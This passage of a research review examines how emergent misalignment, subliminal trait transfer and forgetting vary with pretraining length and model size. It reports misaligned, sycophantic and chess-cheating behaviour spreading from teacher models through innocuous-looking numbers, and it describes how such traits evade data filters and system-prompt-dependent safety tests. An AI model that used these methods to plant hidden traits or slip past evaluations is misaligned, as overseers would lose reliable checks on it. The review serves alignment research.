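Springer and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns one component of its task at a time, strongest first. Let component i have strength p<sub>i</sub> in the pretraining task and f<sub>i</sub> in the fine-tuning task. In the simplest version, fine-tuning changes every component that the network has already learned from p<sub>i</sub> to f<sub>i</sub>, and leaves the others at zero. If the network has learned n components, its pretraining loss after fine-tuning is

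Σ<sub>i≤n</sub> (f<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>)² + Σ<sub>i>n</sub> p<sub>i</sub>²

The first sum is the damage from fine-tuning, and the second is the loss from components the network never learned. For example, three components might have pretraining strengths of 4, 2 and 1 and fine-tuning strengths of 5, 3.5 and 3.

| Components learned | Loss before fine-tuning | Damage from fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning |
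|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 7.25 | 7.25 |

Learning the third component lowers the pretraining loss by 1, but fine-tuning then changes that component by 2, which adds 4 to the loss. The network with the most pretraining is therefore the best before fine-tuning and the worst after it. A real language model is far more complicated, but the example shows how learning more skills can leave more for fine-tuning to damage.

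A more general account uses the curvature of the loss. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise in pretraining loss after a weight change Δ as

½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. A model with high curvature, which researchers call a sharp model, loses more from a change of the same size.

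This formula has no gradient term because pretraining has already made the gradient of the pretraining loss small. Pretraining hasn't done this to the gradients for behaviors it wasn't minimizing, such as hostile answers to harmless questions. For these behaviors, the inner product of gradients described in the first section can still matter more than curvature. A sharp model may therefore forget more without becoming more misaligned, so results on overtraining are only indirect evidence about emergent misalignment.

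### The learning-rate objection

In the later paper *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the fragility mainly to the falling learning rate and question whether the number of tokens causes it. As the learning rate falls, training takes smaller steps and can settle into sharp regions of the loss landscape that larger steps tend to keep it out of.

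Their clearest example is SmolLM3, a 3B model whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell only near the end. Sharpness was flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose steeply. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that Kumar and colleagues' quantization trend also came largely from the learning-rate schedule. They trained a 160M model at a constant learning rate and made several branches, each of which lowered the rate to finish training at a different length. Quantization did similar damage in all the branches, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens.

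Despite this objection, length probably still has some effect. Springer and colleagues' own models all finished with a learning rate of zero, so differences in the final rate can't explain why the longer runs were more fragile. But those runs used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, so a longer run also takes more steps at low rates. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that rounding damage rose noticeably with length under a cosine schedule. When they instead held the rate constant until a short final decay, the damage rose more slowly in a 70M model and stayed stable in a 160M one.

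Developers can also reduce the fragility without shortening pretraining. Watts and colleagues trained 60M-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with a method that penalizes sharpness. After fine-tuning on code to the same loss, these models forgot 80% less than models from standard training. They also added a short phase of the same method to a 1B-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, which reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

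Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, never lowered the learning rate during pretraining. Their models were slightly worse before fine-tuning but better after it, by 0.3 points at 1B and 1.1 points at 8B compared with the best ordinary schedule. A 1B model trained on 2 trillion tokens had a 0.7-point advantage. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that stronger weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during pretraining, also makes models easier to adapt.

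Pretraining length poorly predicts fragility unless you also know the rest of the training recipe. Two models with the same size and compute could respond quite differently to fine-tuning.

### Reverting to pretraining behavior

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that more pretraining makes a model harder to change in a lasting way. It proposes that a fine-tuned model, like a stretched spring, tends to return to its pretraining behavior. The paper calls this elasticity and divides it into resistance, which makes the model hard to move away from that behavior, and rebound, which makes the model return to it quickly once further training disturbs the fine-tuning.

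The theory treats training as data compression. A model with limited capacity compresses several datasets together, and the largest has the most influence. When new data disturb the model, its fit to each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the disturbance should change the fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text.

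To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. The later versions reached a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny. Resistance did not clearly grow with model size. The average difference in loss was 0.024 for Llama2-7B and 0.022 for Llama2-13B.

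The rebound experiment first fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers or favorable film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples performed better at first, but their performance fell faster during the negative training. The initial decline was also faster in larger models (Qwen 0.5B, 4B and 7B) and in models with more pretraining (TinyLlama checkpoints at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). In both cases, the decline then slowed.

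These trends may reflect faster learning rather than a return to pretraining behavior. The second round of training directly taught the negative behavior, so a model that learns faster from each example would also fall faster and then level off, and larger models may learn faster. Using harmless, unrelated data in the second round would have tested reversion better.

### Easier to disturb or harder to change

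The two theories make conflicting predictions about pretrained skills. According to Ji and colleagues' theory, more pretraining data should make the model's fit to that data harder to disturb later. Springer and colleagues measured this fit directly in small models and found the opposite, so the spring analogy seems wrong at least in that respect.

Progressive fragility could also explain the TinyLlama result. If the same negative examples change a later checkpoint more, its safe behavior will disappear faster, even if the model has no tendency to return to its pretrained behavior. The TinyLlama checkpoints come from a single run, so a falling learning rate could have contributed too.

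This evidence best supports the view that longer pretraining, with ordinary schedules, makes both old skills and recent fine-tuning easier to disturb. There is less support for the claim that it makes models harder to change. A persona direction or similar feature that forms early and survives post-training can still be hard to remove, but this doesn't mean the whole model resists change.

In emergent misalignment, the extra fragility from longer pretraining could raise the rate of bad answers after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, so coupling might rise much less than that rate. Fragility could also let the same fine-tuning push a model further along a persona direction, and comparing against matched harmless fine-tuning wouldn't remove that effect. Nobody has measured how large either effect is.

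### The missing measurement

No published study has measured how emergent misalignment changes with pretraining compute while holding model size fixed and letting each model finish its learning-rate schedule. Wen and colleagues come closest, but they followed checkpoints within single runs and found repeated changes of sign rather than a clear trend.

Related studies have varied the content of pretraining instead of its length. In a small artificial world, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of pretraining data that showed the misaligned version of each task. A larger share made misalignment spread further after fine-tuning on a hard task, but made no difference for an easy one. In more realistic models, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that changing how pretraining text portrays AI did not consistently protect against misalignment. All four models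 became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

Pretraining seems to influence where misalignment appears. Zhang and colleagues found that a pretrained model's activations on a test question helped predict how aligned its answer would be after narrow fine-tuning. But this doesn't show whether more pretraining would make the misalignment spread further.

The branching design that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used for quantization would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could train one model at a constant learning rate and create branches of several lengths, lowering the rate at the end of each. They could then fine-tune several checkpoints near each endpoint on harmful and harmless versions of the same data, again with matched task learning. Comparing the results with those from a version kept at the constant rate would help separate the effect of length from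 that of the schedule.

The experiment might not need a large model, since fine-tuning on bad advice has caused broad misalignment at 0.5B parameters. Pretraining a model of that size on 1 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, roughly 1% of the compute for either model in the equal-compute pair.

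## Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though those outputs have no visible connection to the trait. By contrast, a careful reader can see what is wrong with insecure code or reckless medical advice. Subliminal learning is well established when teacher and student are copies of the same model, and usually weak when they aren't. How it changes with model size is mostly unknown, because no controlled comparison covers a wide range of sizes.

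### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, used a system prompt to give a GPT-4.1 model a preference for owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every completion that broke a strict numbers-only format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining completions, without the owl prompt, and asked it questions such as what its favorite animal was.

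The student model named its teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no favorite, did so 12% of the time. That difference of nearly 50 percentage points indicates a strong coupling for a dataset containing only numbers.

Misalignment transfers too. Cloud and colleagues used a model fine-tuned on insecure code as the teacher and had it write out its reasoning on mathematics problems. They kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning, but a student model trained on them still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. Training on numbers from a misaligned teacher had a similar effect, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

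The trait probably did not spread through hints that the filters missed. Language models prompted to classify the data could not reliably detect the trait, and neither could a model that was given the examples in its prompt. The best evidence is that the data did not pass the trait to other models. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of GPT-4.1 nano but not those of Qwen2.5, whereas a hint about owls should affect any model that can interpret it.

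GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception because each could pass traits to the other. The researchers think both models came from the same checkpoint. The published version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), therefore limits its claim to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

### Why imitation pulls the student toward the teacher

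Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough step of training on any teacher output moves the student toward the teacher. At worst, the step leaves it no further away. The case of a squared-error loss shows why. Let θ<sub>0</sub> be the shared starting weights and θ<sub>0</sub> + δ the teacher's weights after it has learned the trait. When the student imitates the teacher's output on some input, one step of size η changes its weights by

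Δ ≈ η J<sup>T</sup>Jδ

Here J is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. The product Jδ is roughly the difference between the two models' outputs, and J<sup>T</sup> converts that difference into a change in the weights. The inner product of the student's change with the teacher's is then

δ · Δ ≈ η ‖Jδ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher whatever the input is about, unless their outputs on that input already agree.

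In an example with two weights, the teacher's change is δ = (3, 1). The output on number prompts rises by 1 per unit of the first weight and falls by 2 per unit of the second, so J = (1, −2) and Jδ = 1. With a step size of η = 0.1, the student moves by (0.1, −0.2), and its distance from the teacher falls from 3.16 to 3.14.

However, the student's second weight moved the wrong way. If the preference for owls depended only on that weight, it would now be slightly weaker. So a student can move closer to the teacher overall without acquiring the trait. The trait is guaranteed to strengthen if the teacher learned it in a single small gradient step, because δ then points in the direction that increases the trait fastest, and any movement along δ increases it.

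The theorem depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. If they don't, the difference in their outputs reflects everything that distinguishes the two models, and the trait is only a tiny part of that. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because a prompted teacher has the same weights the student starts with, so δ is zero.

Another limitation is that real training takes many steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the proof as applying only near the starting weights. As the teacher moves further from them, its outputs become more distinctive, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change.

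The evidence on later steps comes mostly from small image classifiers. In the standard experiment, the teacher learns to recognize handwritten digits and has several extra outputs that its training never uses. The student learns to match only these extra outputs, on images of random noise, yet it learns to recognize digits better than chance. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that the gradients for imitation and for digit recognition stayed weakly aligned throughout this training, and that the alignment helped cause the transfer.

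Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derived how the student's digit scores z change in the one-step case:

Δz ≈ ηη<sub>T</sub> MM<sup>T</sup>(−∇ℓ<sub>T</sub>)

The vector −∇ℓ<sub>T</sub> points toward the correct digit, and η<sub>T</sub> is the teacher's step size. M describes how changes to the extra outputs affect the digit scores through the layers they share. Multiplying by MM<sup>T</sup> can weaken the push toward the correct digit but can't reverse it. The rank of M is at most the number of extra outputs, so a student trained on only a few of them learns only part of what the teacher learned.

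Under this limit, if the teacher's change pointed in a random direction among N weights, k independent outputs would on average reveal only k/N of the change's squared length, so a larger model would need more data for the same transfer. But fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random, and if most of the change lies along a few directions, N may hardly matter.

### Where the numbers hide the trait

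Several groups have tried to find the part of the data that carries the trait. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that certain tokens are entangled, so that making "owl" more likely also makes a particular number, such as 087, more likely. They attribute this to the output layer, which has far more tokens than dimensions. This would be purely incidental coupling, and it should weaken in wider models, where tokens' directions in the output layer overlap less.

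Entangled tokens are probably not the main cause, though. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer survived when Schrodi and colleagues removed these tokens from the data. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes transfer to rare "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different favorites would choose different next numbers. Nief and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that ignoring these positions during training eliminates the effect.

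The same paper calls it surprising that sampled text works, since the student is trained only on the tokens sampled from the teacher and not on the teacher's probabilities. But the average gradient over many sampled tokens is the same as the gradient from the full probabilities, so sampling adds noise without removing the signal. Overcoming that noise may take a lot of data.

In some small models, the signal is much cruder and lies partly in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's sequences, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's sequences with a random draw from those frequencies. This removed any pattern in the order. The resulting data still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in three 160M-parameter Pythia variants and 5–36% in four 1B OLMo models.

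When earlier studies shuffled the teacher's numbers in GPT-4.1 nano and in Qwen and Gemma chat models, most of the transfer disappeared. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, 2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a biased Qwen2.5-7B teacher's sequences from neutral ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

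Larger models may therefore encode traits in subtler patterns, which would make the data they generate harder to screen. However, the Pythia and OLMo models had no chat training, and their teachers learned the preference through fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Either difference, rather than size, could explain the result.

### Steering vectors

Blank and colleagues propose that a student trained on digits picks up its teacher's preference for owls by learning a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the activations. They measured the average change that the trait prompt causes in the teacher's activations and the average change that fine-tuning causes in the student's. These two vectors became closely aligned during training.

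Deleting the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, with the trait prompt still in place, prevented nearly all the transfer. Resetting the student's activations along its own learned vector removed more than half of its new preference. The trait therefore seems to pass mainly, but not entirely, through these vectors.

In this account, adding the "owl" vector shifts everything the model writes, including a very slight shift in its choice of digits. A student that learns to reproduce those small shifts acquires the vector, which then changes its answers about animals too. The account also helps explain prompted teachers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Adding a fixed vector to a layer has the same effect as changing that layer's bias, so a prompted teacher behaves much like one whose weights have changed.

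The account explains why some traits don't transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, students tended to acquire a preference more strongly when its vector was better at steering the original model, with a correlation of 0.75. Preferences for the four animals whose vectors had no effect didn't transfer. Students also learned random vectors from their teachers, but those had no recognizable effect on behavior.

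It also explains why transfer mostly fails between models. The vectors from a Qwen model helped predict the numbers that the same model wrote under a trait prompt, while vectors from an OLMo model made those predictions worse. The effect of "owl" on digits seems to be an accident of each model's training. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student increased transfer, which may fit this explanation if the noise gave the pair more quirks in common.

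If this is right, subliminal learning combines both kinds of coupling. The link from digits to the vector is incidental, and the link from the vector to answers about animals is semantic, like the effect of a persona direction. Scale could strengthen one link and weaken the other, so we can't predict from the mechanism whether transfer should rise or fall with model size.

### More complex traits

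A prompt or a steering vector can easily make a model prefer owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits that are harder to produce this way.

| Trait | Model | Training data | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a small random network (share of variance explained) | Qwen3.6-35B | word lists and ordinary instructions | 0.27 for a simple linear formula | 0.38 | 0.92 |
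| Counting letters | Qwen3.6-35B | ordinary instructions | 27.3% before training | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Qwen3.5-9B | numbers | 0.0% for male names | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Qwen3.6-27B | numbers | 10.9% before training | 58.3% | nearly 100% |

The random network is the most striking case, because the function didn't exist before the experiment, so it can't have been in the student's pretraining data. The original model could barely produce an answer in the right format.

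On two tasks, the student learned something more general than a single steering vector at one layer can express, which counts against the idea that one vector explains everything. Dubiński and colleagues optimized a vector directly on the random-network task, and it scored 0.39 on ordinary test inputs, about the same as the student's 0.38. On inputs between the whole numbers used in training, the vector's score dropped to 0.11, while the student's dropped only to 0.29. On letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8%.

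Most of the complex traits needed a stronger training signal than the one used in the owl experiment. The students in the table learned from the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, except for letter counting, which worked with ordinary sampled text. When trained on sampled text, the random-network student learned the answer format but none of the function. For the French rule, training on sampled text reached at most 17%, even with 50 times as much data.

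### Spread to similar traits

Most studies ask only whether the student picks up the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how data from a teacher with trait z change every related answer z′:

SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [ p<sub>after</sub>(z′) / p<sub>before</sub>(z′) ]

For 30 colors, this gives a 30 × 30 table, which they call the trait-transfer matrix. They computed such matrices for colors, animals and cities in five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

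In 75% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 56%, that answer came from the same group, such as another shade of red. A teacher with a preference for emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald" in its student. With a teacher that had a preference for vermilion, the student's log-probability for "vermilion" was only 0.16 higher than a control student's, which is an increase in probability of about 17%. Its log-probability for "red" was 10.89 higher, which makes "red" more than 50,000 times as likely.

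This may explain why, in the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues, Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals. Measuring only the teacher's trait would make this look like a failed transfer, though the student may have moved toward a related animal instead.

Early in training, the students changed in nearly the same way whatever their teacher's favorite color was. For 29 of the 30 colors, they became less likely to say "blue", which had been the model's usual answer. Differences that depended on the teacher's color mostly appeared later. Without a matched control, a researcher who measures a student too early could therefore mistake a general effect of training on numbers for transfer.

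Adding a teacher's steering vector to the original model best predicted the pattern of transfer in the matrix, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across 12 settings. Measures based on entangled tokens had correlations of at most 0.44, often close to zero. These are only correlations, but they favor the steering-vector account over the entangled-token account.

All the traits in the matrix are related by design. There is a little evidence that the effect can spread beyond related traits. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) trained GPT-2 students on numbers from a sycophantic teacher. The students became sycophantic after about 250 examples and also did worse on truthfulness and reasoning. But the judge was a small model that measured each answer's similarity to a reference text, which is a crude way to detect sycophancy.

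### Rank, data and the system prompt

The title of Nief and colleagues' paper calls subliminal learning a LoRA artifact. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer rose and then fell as LoRA rank increased, peaking at rank 8 for a preference for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences with full fine-tuning in three 7B and 8B models.

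The peak disappears once researchers tune the learning rate at each rank. Using the same Qwen model, Feng (2026) found in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* that high ranks and full fine-tuning need more data than low ranks. Most earlier studies used 10,000 examples. With 250,000, subliminal learning occurred at every rank, and full fine-tuning came close to the adapters as its data grew toward a million examples.

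Repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times helped at high ranks, but two passes through 25,800 different examples helped more. This fits the idea of divergence tokens, since new sequences contain new divergence tokens and repeated sequences don't. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) also treats the amount of teacher data as a main variable.

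Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, so the claim that transfer requires LoRA is wrong. A low LoRA rank does make transfer easier, at least with number sequences. When Feng instead used preference data, with pairs of ordinary answers selected to favor the trait, transfer increased with rank. Feng has no explanation for the reversal.

The system prompt matters at least as much as the rank. Nief and colleagues trained students under one system prompt on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, then tested them under other prompts. The table shows how often the students, all trained at rank 32, mentioned wolves.

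| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

Within each column, the two students trained under a different prompt gave almost the same answers. The preference had nearly disappeared outside the training prompt. The trait also seems tied to particular words. Switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, while switching it on everywhere else produced little.

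A safety test that uses a different system prompt from the training data could therefore miss the trait completely. Sampling can also hide the trait. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but the student almost never said the word for the first thousand steps and then began to say it often. This happened partly because the model's usual sampling settings exclude very unlikely words. The sudden threshold that Vir and Bhatnagar report could have a similar cause, though nobody has checked.

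### Models with different starting weights

The theorem shows that, under its other assumptions, shared starting weights are sufficient for transfer, but it does not show that they are necessary. Tang and colleagues tested whether they are, using small models whose pretraining histories are public. They trained thousands of students under many settings and counted how many developed a stronger preference than every control student.

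| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia-160M model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo-1B model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo-1B, different starting weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
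| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 |

Every condition beat chance, so transfer doesn't require the same starting weights, text, architecture or size. But transfer dropped from 35.3 points to 0.8, and the medians leave out runs that showed no clear transfer. The strongest results between different Pythia models also often came from long training that had damaged the student's general language ability. I think the table is strong evidence that a shared origin matters in practice.

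Results are similar for larger models. Dubiński and colleagues trained a 30B Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers, and it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transfer between model families, such as positive sentiment about New York City, but that experiment used normal-looking prose, which can carry faint hints that any model would pick up.

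Transfer between models is easier when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students generate ordinary text and trained them on the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. The probabilities include those of animal names, even when no animal appears in the text. When the researchers removed the animal names from the training signal, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Much of this transfer may therefore be ordinary imitation of a preference visible in the probabilities.

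### Teaching and learning during pretraining

Tang and colleagues also tested 15 checkpoints between steps 25,000 and 143,000 of pretraining, in several versions of Pythia-160M. Transfer through number sequences stayed weak for most of pretraining and then rose sharply, at a point that differed from model to model. The early teachers had already learned their preferences almost perfectly, so weak teacher preferences don't explain the weak early transfer.

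To find the cause, the researchers paired teachers from each checkpoint with students from every other one. Transfer was close to a simple product:

transfer ≈ (teacher's ability to pass on a trait) × (student's ability to pick it up)

In Pythia, multiplying the teacher checkpoint's ability to teach by the student checkpoint's ability to learn, with a correction for how close together the two checkpoints were, explained about 95–98% of the variation in transfer. Both abilities grew during pretraining, but not at the same rate. The checkpoint at step 85,000 was a better teacher than student. If each ability doubled, transfer between copies of the same checkpoint would quadruple, which may partly explain why the rise in transfer looks so abrupt.

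This is fairly direct evidence that coupling can tighten with more pretraining compute at a fixed parameter count, and it is more consistent than the evidence on insecure code, where the effect kept changing sign between checkpoints. However, it comes mainly from one very small model size, and the learning rate falls during Pythia's pretraining, so here too the effects of training length and learning rate schedule can't be separated. When students learned from full probabilities, transfer appeared by step 4,000, with no late jump. The timing therefore depends on how transfer is measured, though the teachers in the two experiments also learned their preferences in different ways.

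### Comparisons by model size

None of these studies is a controlled sweep over a wide range of sizes. The nearest comparisons all have serious gaps.

| Study | Models | Transfer | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o | found in all three | undisclosed sizes |
| van der Weijden and colleagues | Gemma 4B, Qwen 7B, Ministral 8B | moderate, strong, almost none | three different families |
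| Dubiński and colleagues | Qwen 9B, 27B, 35B | found in all three | different traits at each size |
| Tang and colleagues, number sequences | Pythia 160M and 410M | weak in both directions | only two sizes, both small |
| Tang and colleagues, full probabilities | Pythia 160M to 6.9B | found in most pairs | signal includes animal names |

Results from the GPT-4.1 family don't reliably show a trend with model size because Cloud and colleagues used a different animal in each run. GPT-4.1 nano's result differed between two of their comparisons because the sets of animals were different, so the choice of animals alone can shift the numbers. The experiment is also hard to repeat because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning of these models, as van der Weijden and colleagues found.

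Among the open models, differences between families are much larger than any effect of size. Ministral 8B showed almost no transfer, while the share of answers in which the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favorite politician rose from 0.06% to about 78%. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether a preference for a particular answer letter transfers in eight models and found shifts ranging from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

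A single negative result is also weak evidence that a model isn't susceptible. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues found it in the 8B version. Ministral might also be susceptible with other settings.

The Pythia results with full probabilities cover the widest range. The 160M model passed its preference to every larger model up to 2.8B but picked up little from any of them. Larger models could be better students, which would suggest that coupling tightens with parameter count. But each pair combines two different models, and the result for the 410M student suggests that the animal names accounted for most of the transfer.

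Even comparing sizes within one model family could be misleading if every model got the same amount of data. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B produced no transfer with 10,000 examples and a great deal with a million. Pythia-160M may need far less data, since the standard dataset in Tang and colleagues' number experiments had only 10,000 sequences. If the amount of data needed grows with the number of trainable weights, a study that gave every size 10,000 examples would find less transfer in larger models, even if those models would become just as strongly coupled with enough data.

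## Forgetting old skills and spreading new ones at different sizes

Researchers have long studied coupling as catastrophic forgetting, where fine-tuning on a new task makes a model worse at an old one, and as transfer, where it improves the model at something outside the training data. Larger pretrained image classifiers forget less, but tests on language models don't show a consistent benefit from size. A new reasoning skill does seem to transfer more widely in larger language models, though this may be partly because they learn the skill better.

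### One coupling with two signs

In the gradient account, forgetting and transfer are the same coupling with opposite signs, because a training step on one task can raise the loss on another (forgetting) or lower it (transfer).

Skills the model has already mastered have a gradient close to zero, so the effect of new training on them depends on the curvature of the loss instead. Suppose the loss on an old skill is (w − 1)² and the model starts at the best value, w = 1. A new task that moves w by 0.1 in either direction raises the loss by 0.01, and one that moves it by 0.3 raises the loss by 0.09. New training can therefore only worsen a mastered skill, although it might improve a half-learned one. Larger models usually start with better skills, so they have more to forget, and comparisons between model sizes have to allow for this.

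Most studies of forgetting also lack a matched control, so they can overstate the coupling.

### Pretrained image classifiers

The best-known evidence that larger models forget less comes from Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. They pretrained image classifiers on about 14 million labeled pictures, then taught them to recognize five kinds of object, such as airplanes and cats, and then five others, such as frogs and ships. While learning the second group, a transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first, while one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than 0.5%.

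Larger models also learned the first group better, which might have explained the result. To check, the researchers stopped the first round of training early for some pretrained ResNets (an older type of image network) so that their accuracy matched that of ResNets trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot much less, and the larger ones forgot least. Among the networks trained from scratch, size made no clear difference.

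Ramasesh and colleagues also measured how much the networks' internal representations of different classes overlapped, where zero means the representations are at right angles. For one ResNet, the average overlap between classes from different groups was 0.907 when trained from scratch and 0.466 when pretrained. Overlap fell with size in the pretrained networks, but not clearly in those trained from scratch. This matches the pattern of forgetting and is what we would expect if wider networks have fewer collisions between features. However, it is only a correlation, and the larger networks were deeper as well as wider.

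The networks were much worse at retaining accuracy on their original pretraining task. The table shows this accuracy before and after fine-tuning on either the ten kinds of object or photographs of house numbers.

| Network | Parameters | Before | After objects | After house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest transformer | 5.7M | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Largest transformer | 86.7M | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
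| Smallest ResNet | 14.0M | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| Largest ResNet | 62.6M | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

Training on house numbers, which look least like the pretraining images, caused the most forgetting. Larger transformers forgot less, but size hardly helped the ResNets, so the benefit of size depends on both the architecture and the pair of tasks.

In a smaller experiment, language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters were trained on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. Larger models reached better combined accuracy on the two kinds of text. This is weak evidence that they forget less, because they would predict both kinds better even if they forgot as much as smaller models.

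### Forgetting in language models

*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of larger language models, found the opposite trend. The researchers trained BLOOMZ models on five tasks in a row, including simplifying text and writing headlines. After each task, they measured the percentage drop from the model's original scores on general tests, then averaged the drops over the five stages.

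| BLOOMZ model | General knowledge, start → end | Average drop | Reading, start → end | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2 → 23.8 | 9.5% | 36.8 → 27.3 | 18.0% |
| 1.7B | 28.7 → 24.5 | 10.7% | 42.7 → 30.1 | 24.3% |
| 3B | 30.0 → 24.3 | 14.6% | 48.3 → 31.4 | 27.6% |
| 7.1B | 33.1 → 25.6 | 18.4% | 48.8 → 33.1 | 26.8% |

The larger models forgot more by this measure, but both tests are multiple choice with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Every model ended close to 25% on general knowledge. The 7.1B model dropped further mainly because it was the only one that started well above chance.

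On the reading test, subtracting the 25 points expected by chance from each score reverses the trend. By the end of training, the 1.1B model had lost 81% of its above-chance score, compared with 71% for the 1.7B model, 73% for the 3B model and 66% for the 7.1B model. Luo and colleagues suggest that higher starting scores may explain their result. I think the data are better evidence of a floor in the tests than of greater forgetting in larger models.

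Earlier training also affected forgetting in models of the same size. The 7B LLaMA model dropped by an average of 34.6% on general knowledge, while Alpaca, the same model after training on varied instructions, dropped by 18.1%. That gap is larger than the one between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran a better-designed comparison in *RL's Razor*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3B, 7B and 14B parameters on chemistry questions, then tested them on unrelated skills such as coding, common sense and following instructions. For each size, they tried many learning rates and batch sizes and plotted the best score on those skills at each level of chemistry accuracy. This avoids comparing a well-tuned model of one size with a badly tuned model of another.

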